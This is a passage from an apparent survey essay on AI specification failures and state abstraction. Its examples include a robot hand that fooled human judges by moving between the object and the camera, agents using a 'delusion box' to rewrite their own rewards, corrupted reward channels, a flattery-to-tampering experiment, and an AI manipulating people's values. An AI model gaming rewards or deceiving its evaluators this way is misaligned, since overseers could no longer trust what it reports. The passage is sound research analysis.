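Language models raise a further problem because the theory's conditions refer to a single reward function. A language model first learns to predict text, with no reward from an environment, and then usually goes through several more training stages with different objectives. An abstraction that suits the last stage shows which distinctions the model can drop at that stage, but the model may still keep distinctions it learned earlier, as Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from their first goal.

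Turner's point about encodings applies more easily to neural networks. For a model that only reads text, the ground state is its input text. A real request and a test with the same wording are the same state, so no training can make the model treat them differently. When the wording differs, whether the model responds to the difference again depends on what it has learned.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square on grids written out as text. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly change its performance, so it wasn't relying on a rule like "always go right".

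The model was less reliable when a grid contained a key but no door. It picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were suboptimal, but three quarters of those went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and didn't always suppress the association. This resembles the behaviour of the keys-and-chests agents, except that the habit would come from an earlier stage of training and compete with a goal stated in the prompt. The evidence for this conjecture is behavioural, since the study did not trace the preference for keys to any internal feature.

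Arghal and colleagues measured how well the model's activations encode the map by training small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from them. A nonlinear probe identified around 70 per cent of cells correctly, and placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average. On grids where the nonlinear probe was 76 per cent accurate, a linear probe identified only 39 per cent of cells correctly. After the model had reasoned about its move, the nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the next action became easier to decode from the activations.

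They then tested whether the model's blurred map could explain its mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. That would mean many of the errors came from misperceiving the grid rather than from pursuing the wrong goal. But the figure was only 37 per cent in the most maze-like grids, where a randomly chosen direction would match a single best move a quarter of the time. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so the probe's map is at best an approximation of whatever the model uses.

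The researchers also did not show that the model uses the information the probes read. They replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. Mini and colleagues had stronger evidence for their maze agent, because editing the cheese channels redirected it.

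Most other studies of unintended generalization in language models examine only behaviour. The conjecture that Ngo and colleagues discuss about InstructGPT's answers to questions on crime is based on what the model wrote, and the experiment in which flattery led to tampering recorded what the models did. Mishra and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment didn't examine activations either, but it gives some evidence of what the models computed, because their written reasoning often contained information that they didn't use in their choices. This puts the models in the middle row of the table, or perhaps the last, rather than among networks that never compute the information they need.

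If so, a little retraining on shuffled options should have reconnected the reasoning with the answer, but it did so for only some of the models. Either the habit is harder to undo than this explanation implies, or the other models had lost more than their written reasoning shows.

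## What goes wrong when the designer's abstraction is too coarse or can be fooled?

In CoinRun and the Frozen T-Maze, the designer's reward was correct, and the agents failed because they ignored something the reward depended on. The designer's abstraction can also cause failures, either because it leaves out something important or because the sensor, classifier or person detecting its features makes mistakes.

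### Merged outcomes that differ in value

Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded when the floor is bare. The floor is bare if the dirt is in the bin, which the designer values at +1, but also if the dirt is under the rug, which the designer values at −1. The specification doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so it must give both the same reward $k$. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the robot's total reward. The rug is one step away, and the bin is five steps away.

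| What the robot does | Value to the designer | Return under the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the dirt to the bin | 0.5 | $k-0.5$ |
| Sweeps the dirt under the rug | −1.1 | $k-0.1$ |
| Leaves the dirt where it is | 0 | 0 |

The robot uses the rug if $k$ is above 0.1 and does nothing if $k$ is below 0.1, so no value of $k$ gets the dirt into the bin.

Setting $k$ to a bare floor's average value to the designer doesn't help either. If human cleaners use the bin nine times in ten, that average is 0.8. But a robot with this reward uses the rug every time, which lowers the average to −1. In the corridor, the mix of ground states changed because somebody moved the coin, whereas here the robot changes it by maximising its reward.

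A finer abstraction solves this problem if the designer thinks of the rug and the robot's sensors can detect what is under it. The designer can then split "bare floor" into two abstract states and reward only one of them.

### Objectives that omit features

Designers can rarely list everything they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a robot optimises an incomplete list. The paper describes a state by $L$ numbers, called attributes. The human's utility $U$ depends on all of them, while the robot's proxy objective $\tilde{U}$ depends on only $J<L$ of them. The abstraction $\phi$ keeps the $J$ listed attributes and merges all states that differ only in the others.

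Their results rest on these assumptions:

- The human always wants more of every attribute.
- A state $s$ is feasible if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute. Attributes therefore compete for a shared resource.
- Each attribute $i$ has a lower limit $b_i$.
- The proxy increases with every listed attribute and never changes.
- The robot keeps changing the state until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

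They prove in their first theorem that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit there. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resource to raise a listed attribute.

This may be tolerable if the lower limits are mild. The second theorem identifies when it is not. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, the set

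$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact, which means closed and bounded. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than $u$. Under this condition, for every $u$ and every incomplete proxy, optimisation eventually pushes utility down to $u$ or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness is also necessary. Without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that a robot can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

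Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible course of optimisation. Its lower limit is 0 because reducing an attribute below 0 raises the sum of squares instead of lowering it.

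| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises with the proxy until it reaches its maximum of 20, then falls with every further gain in the proxy. The proxy's last gain of 1 per cent lowers utility by almost 2 units.

A finer abstraction gives only partial protection. If the designers add diversity to the proxy, utility ends at 17.3, higher than at the start. But the theorem applies to every incomplete proxy, so omitting a single attribute is enough to cause unlimited loss if that attribute can fall without limit.

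The assumption about shared resources also restricts what the theorem covers. Omitted features are most dangerous when the agent can gain by sacrificing them. A corridor agent rewarded for reaching the right end misses some coins, but ignoring them doesn't get it there any faster, so further optimisation doesn't make the outcome worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, further assuming that $U$ is concave and $C$ convex. One is to make the robot keep all omitted attributes at their starting values. Each abstract state then contains only one state that the robot can reach, so a reward over abstract states can express the human's utility again. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed for it.

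The other remedy is for the human to update the proxy as the world changes. The right attributes to list are those with the highest sensitivity, the gain in utility per unit of resource:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

In the recommendation example this equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' proxy is good. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the human should switch the system off. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates and never wastes resources. A wasteful robot could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The human also has to observe the omitted attributes to know when to step in.

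With both remedies, the system reaches the best possible state. At each update, the human lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper as one of several that discuss limiting an agent's optimisation to protect against misspecified objectives.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

A specification can contain every distinction that matters and still fail because a detector gets some of them wrong. Researchers have studied this problem with reward machines, which state a task in terms of symbols for events such as "at the coffee machine". A labelling function supplies the symbols:

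$$\mathcal{L}:\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{S}\to 2^{\mathcal{P}}.$$

The labelling function maps each step, consisting of a state, an action and the next state, to a label, which is the set of events in the vocabulary $\mathcal{P}$ that occurred. The reward machine has a small number of states of its own. Each label can move it from one state to another, and these moves determine the reward.

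*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in an office grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. It observes only its position, which doesn't reveal whether it has already fetched the coffee. A reward machine keeps track of this by changing state when the agent reaches the coffee machine. The agent's position and the reward machine's state together determine the reward, so standard learning algorithms work again.

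This is possible only if the sequence of labels preserves enough of the agent's history to determine the reward. A vocabulary with one symbol for both coffee and tea would fail this condition for someone who wanted coffee, just as "bare floor" merges the bin and the rug. Noise causes trouble even when the vocabulary meets the condition.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studies agents that act without access to the true labels. They receive the true reward during training, so the specified objective is correct, but they must estimate which state the reward machine is in. In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but some cells contain iron pyrite, which the robot can't reliably distinguish from gold. The table compares three ways of estimating the reward machine's state.

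| Method | How it estimates whether the robot has gold | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Treats gold as certain if its probability is at least 50 per cent | Often dug pyrite at a nearby cell it rated 60 per cent likely to hold gold, then went straight to the depot |
| Independent updating | Combines probabilities as if each dig gave new evidence | Dug repeatedly in the same cell |
| Temporal dependency modelling | Estimates the machine's state from the whole history | Dug in several different cells |

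Independent updating fails because errors at the same cell are linked. If a cell has a 0.3 chance of containing gold, independent updating gives an estimate of $1-0.7^2=0.51$ after two digs there and 0.97 after ten. The correct probability is 0.3 however often the robot digs, because either every dig there yields gold or none does.

The other tasks produced similar failures. One agent, which had only a forward-facing camera, drove along a road with a traffic light. With the naive method, it often reversed through red lights, when it couldn't see their colour. In another task, the agent had to clean a kitchen before leaving the house. With independent updating, it often stayed in the foyer. Each chore had some chance of being done already, and the agent kept counting that chance as new evidence until it was confident that the kitchen was clean.

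A more accurate classifier would not always fix independent updating. Li and colleagues call a method consistent if it gives the correct probabilities whenever its classifier is ideal. All three methods are consistent when the agent can observe the full state, but only temporal dependency modelling is consistent when parts of the state are hidden. That method performed almost as well as an agent with the true labels. However, it needs examples of the machine's true states for the specific task, and events that are rare in the data may be hard to learn.

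Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their method first converts sensor readings into probabilities of events, which matters most when events are rare. If an event happens on one step in 20 and the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, only about a third of its detections are correct. A logic program then searches for a simple machine that explains the recorded histories, with a smaller penalty for failing to explain uncertain ones. The agent learns a new machine whenever its experience seems to contradict the current one. The agent performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than a network that had to remember the history without a reward machine.

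Adding symbols wouldn't have helped the mining robot, because a separate symbol for pyrite is useless if no sensor can detect pyrite. More symbols also give the detector more chances to be wrong. The successful method instead distinguished more finely between histories, such as ten digs in one cell and one dig in each of ten cells.

### Labels that the agent can change

Random errors in the reward itself can be fairly harmless. Suppose the true reward $r$ is 0 or 1, and a detector reports success falsely with probability $p$ and misses a real success with probability $q$. The average reported reward is

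$$p+(1-p-q)\,r.$$

As long as $p+q<1$, a success still earns more on average than a failure, so an agent facing a single choice prefers the right option. This reasoning fails if the error rate differs between states, because the agent can raise its reward by seeking out states where the detector is wrong.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider the extreme case of a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. If the outside world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

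$$o_t=d(o^e_t),$$

where the agent chooses the function $d$ as part of its action. At first $d$ changes nothing. A designer who defines the reward over observations has merged every state that looks the same to the agent. A state in which the world is as it should be falls into the same group as one in which the box only makes it look that way.

They examine four idealised agents. The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward signal to the maximum. To see when, let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$, while leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar{r}+(1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

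$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

With $\bar{r}=0.5$, the agent needs to be only two thirds sure that the box exists. An agent with a goal defined over observations uses the box to produce those observations sooner, and an agent that tries to predict its observations uses it to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from a signal it wrote itself. This is little help to a designer who wants the agent to do a particular job. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and their agents are not computable.

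Finer observations don't help, since all of them pass through the delusion box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* instead proposes defining utility over the agent's model of its environment. This requires an accurate model, but the paper points out that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The proposal also assumes that the designer can find the intended things in the model, such as diamonds rather than pictures of diamonds.

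### What an agent can learn from a corrupted reward

The delusion box shows what an agent might do if it can control its reward signal. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask whether an agent that wanted the true reward could recover it. They add a corruption function $C_s$ to the usual model. In state $s$ the agent observes

$$\hat{R}(s)=C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big),$$

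where $\dot{R}$ is the true reward. One example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. Another comes from a boat-racing game, in which a trained agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. The model covers faulty sensors, mistaken specifications and deliberate tampering alike.

Their main negative result is a "No Free Lunch" theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

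$$\text{Reg}(\pi)\ge\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi'}\text{Reg}(\pi'),$$

where $\text{Reg}$ is the regret in the worst possible environment, measured in true reward. No amount of learning can therefore reduce worst-case regret to less than half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a state with true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ in the original has true reward $1-\dot{R}(s)$ in the mirror. The mirror's corruption function makes the observed rewards the same as in the original, so the agent can't tell the two apart and behaves the same way in both. Over ten steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to 10, so an agent that earns 8 in one earns 2 in the other. The robot may suspect that the reward in the shower is false, but it can't rule out that the reward for baking cakes is false and the shower is what its designers wanted.

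The agent can still do badly under stronger assumptions. Everitt and colleagues limit how many states can be corrupt and assume an easy environment, with no traps and plenty of rewarding states, but in some cases average regret per step still approaches $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, this is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The result applies both to an agent that maximises observed reward and to one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. After exploring, the second agent settles on the state that seems best given its evidence, but the same evidence also fits an environment where that state is the worst.

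A finer abstraction wouldn't solve this, because the robot already knows when it is in the shower. It lacks independent evidence about how valuable being there is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so if the reward it observes there is falsely high, it has no other evidence to correct the error. Everitt and colleagues therefore study "decoupled" feedback, where an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For instance, a person could evaluate the shower while the robot is in the laboratory.

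Suppose the feedback the agent receives is corrupt in at most $q$ states. The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case a majority vote must be right, because at most $q$ of the votes are false. If every state meets one of these conditions, the average regret of the agent that seeks true reward falls to zero over time. The argument assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, so it gives no protection against a supervisor who misjudges the shower no matter where the agent is.

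### The hand in front of the camera

Human judges can also be the detector. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network $\hat{r}$ learned to predict their choices by

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1,a_t^1)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1,a_t^1)}+e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2,a_t^2)}},$$

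where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips and the sums run over their observations and actions. The agent then trained on $\hat{r}$ as its reward. With about an hour of feedback, the method taught simulated agents behaviours such as a backflip, for which it would be hard to write a reward function.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a failure of this method in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The two states looked the same on video even though they differed in the one respect that mattered, whether the hand was holding the object, and the hand could reach the wrong state as easily as the right one.

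More of the same feedback would not have corrected this. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stops an agent from exploiting mistakes in $\hat{r}$. In the grasping task, however, the judges themselves were wrong, and $\hat{r}$ may have predicted their choices accurately. Adding a touch sensor for the network alone would not have been enough either, because feedback from judges who still saw the same picture would not have trained the network to use the extra reading.

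OpenAI solved this particular problem with a finer abstraction. It added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could distinguish states that looked the same in the plain video. Such a cue works as long as the agent can't find another position that looks right with the lines in place. It wouldn't work with the delusion box, because an agent that controls the whole image can also draw the lines.

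### Abstract goals that no reachable state satisfies

Some agents plan by choosing subgoals, each of which stands for a set of states. The planner can choose a subgoal the agent cannot reach, and the agent will pursue it even if the reward is correct and every label is accurate.

Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, describe a case caused by a coarse abstraction. An agent moves continuously through rooms while a planner works on a grid designed by a human expert. A door is thinner than a grid cell, so the cell containing it also includes space on both sides. If the abstraction treats that cell as one state, the planner can't distinguish which side of a locked door the agent is on, and it may set a subgoal on the far side.

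This violates the transition condition of model-irrelevance because the same move is possible from one side of the door and impossible from the other. If the abstract MDP gives the two sides equal weight, the move's success probability is 0.5 in the model, although the true probability is either 0 or 1. Jewett and Saisubramanian solved the problem with a finer abstraction that assigned the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell.

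An impossible subgoal does not necessarily stop the agent from learning the task, because in their method subgoals only guide the agent, which still earns its real reward for completing the task. They prove that with unlimited training the best policy stays optimal even under a very inaccurate abstraction. With limited training, however, the choice of abstraction greatly affects performance. In mazes without doors, an abstraction that represented each room as a single state had only one state for the whole maze, so it offered almost no guidance and the agent performed poorly.

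Other planners use a neural network to generate subgoals, which creates further ways to fail. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, which appeared at a 2025 conference, give a formal definition. Let $D_\pi(s,g)$ be the number of steps until an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ first reaches a state in the target $g$. The target is infeasible within $\tau$ steps if

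$$p\big(D_\pi(s,g)\le\tau\big)=0.$$

An agent that plans by generating target states can choose targets it can't reach. In one grid game, for example, an agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can't drop either item. Once it has the sword, it can no longer reach any target state without the sword. Other targets are never reachable, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it. A planner can still assign a high value to either kind of target, because it has no experience of what happens after reaching one. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that most such agents blindly trust the targets they generate.

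The proposed remedy is an evaluator, a separate network that estimates how long the agent will take to reach each target. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, it updates its estimate by

$$D_\pi(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D_\pi(s',g),$$

with the right-hand $D_\pi$ set to 0 if $s'$ satisfies the target and to infinity if the episode ends without reaching it. For an impossible target, every update pushes the estimate upwards. The planner rejects targets that the evaluator considers out of reach, then generates new ones or explores.

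The evaluator has to train on impossible targets to recognise them. Training targets are usually states that the agent reached in the same episode, and most of these are feasible. Zhao and colleagues therefore drew half of the targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the generator itself. If the agent picked up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, the evaluator can learn by comparing the two that an agent with only the sword can't reach a state with only the shield.

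One test of this used Skipper, a planner trained on 50 versions of the game. About 3 per cent of the targets it generated were never reachable, and another 5 per cent were unreachable from the current state. With the evaluator, Skipper estimated distances more accurately, chose fewer impossible targets and did better in new versions of the game. The evaluator also helped LEAP, a planner that is more vulnerable because it builds chains of subgoals. If 8 per cent of subgoals were impossible, independently of one another, about a third of five-subgoal chains would contain at least one impossible subgoal.

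Finer targets help when a target is impossible because its coarseness hides a locked door, but they can also create impossible targets. Zhao and colleagues prove that unreachable states don't affect a target's feasibility, so a target is infeasible only if all its states are unreachable. Splitting a feasible target can therefore produce smaller targets that the agent can't reach.

The evaluator assesses only whether the agent can reach a target, not whether the designer would want it to. It also relies on an indicator of whether a state satisfies the target. If the agent can trigger that indicator falsely, as the robot hand did with its human judges, the evaluator will learn to rate the target as easy to reach.

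## What happens to an objective when the agent's model of the world changes?

Theories of state abstraction usually take the ground states as given and specify which of them an agent may merge. But an agent that learns more about the world may replace those states. Its ontology, the set of states and entities it uses to model the world, may then no longer contain what its objective refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis.

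Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all. The utility function $U$ is defined only on the states of the old classical model $O_0$, so it gives no value to any state of the new quantum model $O_1$. After switching models, the agent predicts the world better but cannot rank the outcomes it predicts.

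An agent whose utility depends only on its sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and readings are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc instead proposes a procedure for translating $U$ between finite state models. At each step the agent chooses an action $x$, the model moves to a new hidden state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the transition probabilities, and a matrix $A$ holds the probabilities of the readings in each state. Both models use the same actions and readings, because the agent's body hasn't changed.

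The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so $\phi(o\mid s)$ is the probability that the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $o$. The value of a new state is then an average over old states:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{o\in O_0}\phi(o\mid s)\,U(o).$$

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc adds a map in the opposite direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. With the two maps, each model should be able to simulate the other:

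$$\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\approx T_1^x,\qquad \phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1}\approx T_0^x,\qquad A_0\phi\approx A_1,\qquad A_1\phi^{-1}\approx A_0.$$

The expression $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ translates a new state into the old model, predicts the action's effect there, and translates the result back. A program measures each mismatch by KL divergence and adjusts both maps to minimize the total.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four old cells.

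| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect, but this case is easy because the sensors identify the right end in both models. With the other goal, the middle cell gets half the value. The 0.5 arises because "old cell 3" has no definite meaning in a longer corridor, not because the agent is uncertain about the facts, since it knows exactly where it is when it stands in that cell.

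De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this is less true of the middle cell, which returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large models. It doesn't yet cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths or an agent that gets new sensors.

### How the maps compare with bisimulation

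When the new model is finer than the old one, $\phi$ works like a state abstraction, with the old states as abstract states. If $\phi$ assigns each new state to a single old one, the translated utility is $U(\phi(s))$, an objective over abstract states, so it ignores any distinction the agent has just discovered. For example, if the old model had a single state for a bare floor, an agent that later learns about rugs will still not care whether the dirt is under one.

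In this notation, the transition half of bisimulation requires $\phi\,T_1^x=T_0^x\phi$, meaning that predicting in the new model and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then predicting. De Blanc's criterion has no condition on rewards, since only the old model has rewards, and uses sensor readings instead. It is also stricter about transitions, because the old model has to predict the new states themselves. In Abel's wide hallway, for example, an abstraction can safely drop the agent's left-right position. A prediction that passes through the coarse model loses that position, so with $N$ cells across the hallway and a uniform guess, the mismatch is $\ln N$ for every state. Harmless coarseness and conflict between the models therefore both increase the total mismatch.

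Matching models by their structure can also leave the meaning of a goal undetermined. Suppose an agent wants a coin in a sealed box to lie heads up. One action turns the coin over, but no sensor detects which side is up. If $\phi$ swaps heads and tails, the models still simulate each other equally well, because turning a coin over works the same way from either side. De Blanc's criterion gives the original and swapped maps the same score, so it can't determine which new state the agent should prefer.

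### The diamond maximizer

The designers of De Blanc's agent can read both of its models. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, also considers models that nobody can read. Its test case is an agent with unlimited computing power and the single goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The designers could measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four others, but they may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or how the agent's model represents them.

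Representation is the obstacle for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its observations and rewards. A program that correctly predicts the images from AIXI's camera may contain a detailed model of the world, but in a format the designers don't know. They can read only the predicted images, so they can't count the diamonds in the model. If they reward the agent for pictures of diamonds instead, it can take control of the camera and show it such pictures. The same problem arises with other labels that an agent can manipulate.

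The designers might therefore restrict the agent to hypotheses they can read. In Arbital's example, the designers know about atoms but not nuclei. Every hypothesis describes a universe of classical atoms, in which a carbon atom is a token of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens bound to exactly four others.

Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on counting carbon atoms. The agent can't do this, because none of its hypotheses contains nuclei. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Strictly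 speaking, it never has an ontological crisis, because its utility function stays well defined, but the function applies to a kind of universe that the agent isn't in.

Giving the agent today's physics would prevent this failure, but later discoveries could cause the same problem. According to Arbital, a practical agent would probably have the problem even sooner. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics.

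Even a good translation requires judgement about new cases. An agent that has learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but is heavier. Its old definition gives no answer, because the old model had only one kind of carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which can't be settled by facts about brains alone. When a goal has several possible translations, Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of maximising a weighted mixture. That is also good advice for de Blanc's middle cell, though the agent has to find "the programmers" in its new model.

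Arbital's other suggestions include a language for hypotheses in which causes are explicit. The utility function could then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds, rather than to the pictures.

A commenter on the article objects that the problem arises only because the world model is written by hand. An agent that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed. This is a strong objection to type-6 tokens, which nobody would use in practice, but it holds only if the process would arrive at the same concept the second time.

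### Values that depend on hidden variables

A similar problem arises between a person and an AI that is supposed to help them. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) treats the person as an agent that maximises expected utility in a causal model of the world. Most variables in such a model, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, meaning that the person infers them instead of observing them. People's values depend on the real state of these variables, not just on how they appear.

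As long as the person's model stays fixed, their behaviour doesn't reveal this. Write $u(\Lambda)$ for utility as a function of the latent variables $\Lambda$, and define

$$\tilde{u}(o,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[u(\Lambda)\mid o,a\right],$$

where $o$ stands for the person's observations and $a$ for their actions. Someone who maximised $\tilde{u}$, which depends only on observations and actions, would make exactly the same choices. The two objectives can separate once the model changes, because $u$ then uses new estimates of the latent variables while $\tilde{u}$ keeps the old ones. A change of model can therefore be a distinguishing situation.

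Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model. A variable may correspond to nothing, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that uses the person's model may predict the world badly, but one with a better model may lack the variables that the person's utility function takes as inputs.

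Wentworth describes several failures that follow from this. An AI might show people pictures of possible worlds to rank. If they give low rankings only to worlds where they notice mass graves in the news, the AI may infer that they want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can predict the consequences, and they may lack the concepts to understand some actions, as premodern people would have with genetic engineering. Observing people's choices isn't enough either, because a person can care about the happiness of strangers whom those choices will never affect.

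A review of Wentworth's post notes that the problem closely resembles de Blanc's, except that the translation is from one agent to another rather than from an agent's old model to its new one. The reviewer proposes settling the translation in advance. The utility function refers to one fixed and deliberately vague model, and every hypothesis $h$ the agent might adopt comes with a map $\iota_h$ into that model that is consistent with its transitions. The reward in a state $s$ of the hypothesis is then $r(\iota_h(s))$. The agent can change its mind about physics without losing its goal, but it can only adopt hypotheses that fit the vague model, so if that model includes ghosts, every hypothesis must also include them in some form.

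### Depression, ghosts and deference

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski separates several difficulties that discussions of Wentworth's post had treated as one. One is that people lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully. Another is that their behaviour is consistent with more than one set of values. A third is that an AI still uncertain about those values may have a reason to manipulate people into wanting something easier. Demski thinks Wentworth's post is mainly about a further problem, the mismatch between two ontologies.

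Demski uses the example of depression, which many psychologists think is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition. Suppose people want to eliminate depression but can think of it only as a single condition, while an AI models all the links between symptoms but has no variable for depression. The AI should not try to convince people that they are cured. It also should not fall back on their cruder model, because that would waste its better understanding.

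Wentworth suggests translating between the two ontologies as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case an AI should not simply use the best of the bad ones. Demski proposes instead that the AI use models that, according to people's own beliefs, track the things they care about. Someone can similarly trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge their depression better than they can, without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. The AI's estimates should agree with the truth as people conceive of it, not with people's own estimates, which the AI could change by deceiving them.

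The ghost example drew the most objections. If there are no ghosts, it seems nobody needs to make them happy. Demski therefore imagines a society whose members value honesty and diligence and forbid murder in order to please the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values without the old justification, give them up, or keep only some. If they don't trust their own first reaction, an AI that predicts it perfectly still doesn't know what they would want on reflection.

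One commenter replies that most human motives don't involve ghosts even then, so people would go on protecting their families. Another objects that people don't have precise values for an AI to approximate, because their values are vague and they also have opinions about how others should interpret those values. Both replies make a total collapse of values seem less likely, but neither provides a rule for the values that do depend on the missing variable.

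An AI trained on human language may well have variables that match "diamond" or "depression", which would solve part of the problem. Its designers would still have to find those variables and make the AI's objective depend on them. The maze agent with cheese channels had a variable for the cheese but often went to the corner instead.

### The hope that different minds find the same abstractions

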